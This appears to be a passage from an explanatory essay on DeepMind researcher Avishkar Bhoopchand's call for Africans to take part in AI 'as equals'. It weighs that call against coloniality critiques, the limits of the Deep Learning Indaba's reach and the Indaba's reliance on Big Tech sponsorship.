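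His phrase "show up" makes equality sound as if it depends partly on how Africans conduct themselves. Many African scholars put the emphasis elsewhere. *Whose responsibility?* (Eke, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on coloniality, meaning patterns of power and knowledge that colonial rule established and that outlasted it. On this view, African states are politically independent, but institutions in rich countries still supply most of the rules, expertise and money for responsible AI, and present their own understanding of privacy or harm as universal. Someone can therefore show up as an equal and still find that others have already set the terms of the discussion.

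Eke and colleagues based their account on 63 works, including 19 journal articles and 13 blogs. They included only academic works by African scholars, and only those in English, so the review leaves out research written in French, Arabic or Portuguese. It is a good guide to what these critics argue, but readers can't learn much from it about how many Africans agree. Eke and colleagues argue for several traditions existing side by side, rather than for African standards replacing Western ones for everybody. That is compatible with Bhoopchand's remark, in which he asks for equality and not a reversal of roles.

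Georgina Curto, Bhoopchand and five others made a more ambitious case in a 2025 Nature Africa commentary. According to United Nations University's summary, they argue that grassroots AI communities across Africa show how locally driven innovation can produce AI that is more inclusive, does more social good and fits its context better. The rest of the world could therefore learn from Africa. In the accompanying interview, Curto also discusses the need for equitable collaboration in both directions. This is close to dealing "as equals", but Bhoopchand did not take part in the interview.

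The commentary's title describes Africa as "leading the global effort", which is surprising given how little computing power the continent has. The description makes sense only if one measures leadership by how well AI meets people's needs, and United Nations University does present these communities as moving beyond conventional measures of technological progress. That is a reasonable standard, and arguably a better one than the size of a model. But to show that Africa leads by this standard, someone would have to do more than list promising African projects. They would have to compare those projects with others elsewhere and find that the African ones helped more people, or helped each person more, for the money spent.

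### Presence, authority and money

One objection to almost everything Bhoopchand does inside DeepMind is that being present when decisions are made does not give a person authority over them. An engineer may point out that a system fails in Hausa, and a manager may release it anyway. Moletsane distinguishes participation in innovation from inclusion in governance for much the same reason.

Bhoopchand asks people with power to act as allies by using it for those who have less. This could help the engineer, but it depends on the manager's goodwill. The Deep Learning Indaba has recently begun to seek influence outside companies too. In its report on 2025, it made influence over global debates a formal aim for the first time and cited Marivate's election to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Such a panel can advise governments, but it can't order a company to change a product.

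A handful of employees also can't speak for a continent. Moletsane stresses how much countries differ, with entrepreneurs and financial technology driving AI in Nigeria and the state leading in Rwanda. The Deep Learning Indaba blog post *The Tensions of Pursuing African Excellence in Innovation* likewise says that "no single African experience is the same". Bhoopchand has not answered this objection directly, but he asked for a "diverse set of voices", which suggests he doesn't expect one person to represent everybody.

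The Indaba includes a wider range of people than any company's African staff could, but it has gaps too. In Deep Learning Indaba's *Indaba 2023 Report* (2024), the trustees said the meeting had now been to all parts of the continent, but they listed only the south, east, north and west, not Central Africa. People from 54 countries came to the 2025 meeting in Kigali, but Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda sent the most. Women made up 40% to 44% of attendees, depending on which of the organisers' figures one uses, down from 50% the year before. Nearly everyone there was a student, researcher or professional. Other people with a stake in AI, such as farmers who get crop advice from chatbots, are unlikely to apply.

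The most awkward objection is that Bhoopchand criticises unequal dealings with the West while working for a Western technology company, and that such companies help fund the Indaba. Its donors in 2025 included Google DeepMind, Google, Apple and Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) calls itself a longtime partner.

Sponsors' aims also differ from the Indaba's in places. In a statement on the Deep Learning Indaba website, the Gates Foundation praises such organisations for speeding up the spread of AI across Africa and says that AI's benefits depend on wide adoption. Adoption is a different goal from shaping or owning the technology, because Africans could use AI widely as customers without doing either.

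Bhoopchand has not publicly replied to this objection, but the Indaba's finances and governance suggest a reply. No donor provides as much as 15% of the annual budget, and the donors also include charities, research funders and African companies. Losing any one of them would hurt the Indaba but probably not close it. However, the Indaba lists Google and Google DeepMind separately and does not say whether it counts them as one donor. If it counts them as two, Google as a whole could be providing almost 30%.

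The trustees have a legal duty to put the charity's purposes first. They keep a formal register of risks, and an external auditor checks the accounts. These protections are useful, especially against the misuse of money, but they do less to counter a shared outlook, which can influence decisions without anyone giving instructions. Bhoopchand sits on the executive board but is not a trustee. At least four of the board's eight members (Bhoopchand, Shakir Mohamed, Ulrich Paquet and Amal Rannen-Triki) have worked at DeepMind.

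The best sign of independence is what people say at the Indaba and on its website. Birhane's doubts about the benefits of AI appeared there, and Nigatu's workshop took place at a meeting that Google helped to pay for. Sponsors evidently tolerate criticism, at least of this general kind. A harder test would be for the Indaba to publicly oppose a particular product of one of its main donors.

The Indaba's organisers chose "Sovereign Intelligence" as the theme of the 2026 meeting, and defined it as Africa's ability to build, look after and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. The theme is theirs rather than Bhoopchand's, and it goes further than he has, because sovereignty implies control, while two parties can deal as equals even if each depends on the other.

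Nigatu reports that current approaches to sovereignty deal mainly with data. People at the Lagos workshop thought sovereignty must also cover computing infrastructure, policy, funding and economic returns to local communities. Some participants pointed to China and India as countries that had broken away from foreign influence in technology. Others replied that this had harmed people and the environment, and that Africa should not simply copy it. There was also a call to encourage African businesses to invest, since most of the money still comes from the West. More African investment would answer the objection about sponsors better than any rule about donors, but the Indaba can't bring it about alone.

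### What he hopes AI will do

Bhoopchand has not defined beneficial AI, but his remarks suggest he means AI that serves everyone and helps to solve serious human problems. His most developed example is medicine. He told DeepMind that depression and similar conditions affect hundreds of millions of people, but that we seem to understand little about their causes and so have few treatments. He hoped that general AI systems, working with human experts, would change this in the "not too distant future".

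In this picture, AI helps experts without replacing them, mainly by discovering causes. Bhoopchand did not connect this hope with his views on representation, but the two seem clearly related. People describe low mood differently across languages and cultures, so a system that had learned about depression only from American patients might misjudge a patient in rural Malawi.

In his published remarks, Bhoopchand takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI, the possibility that it could cause a very large-scale disaster, or on methods of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He may well have views on both, as many people at Google DeepMind do, but we can infer little about them from his concern with who builds AI.
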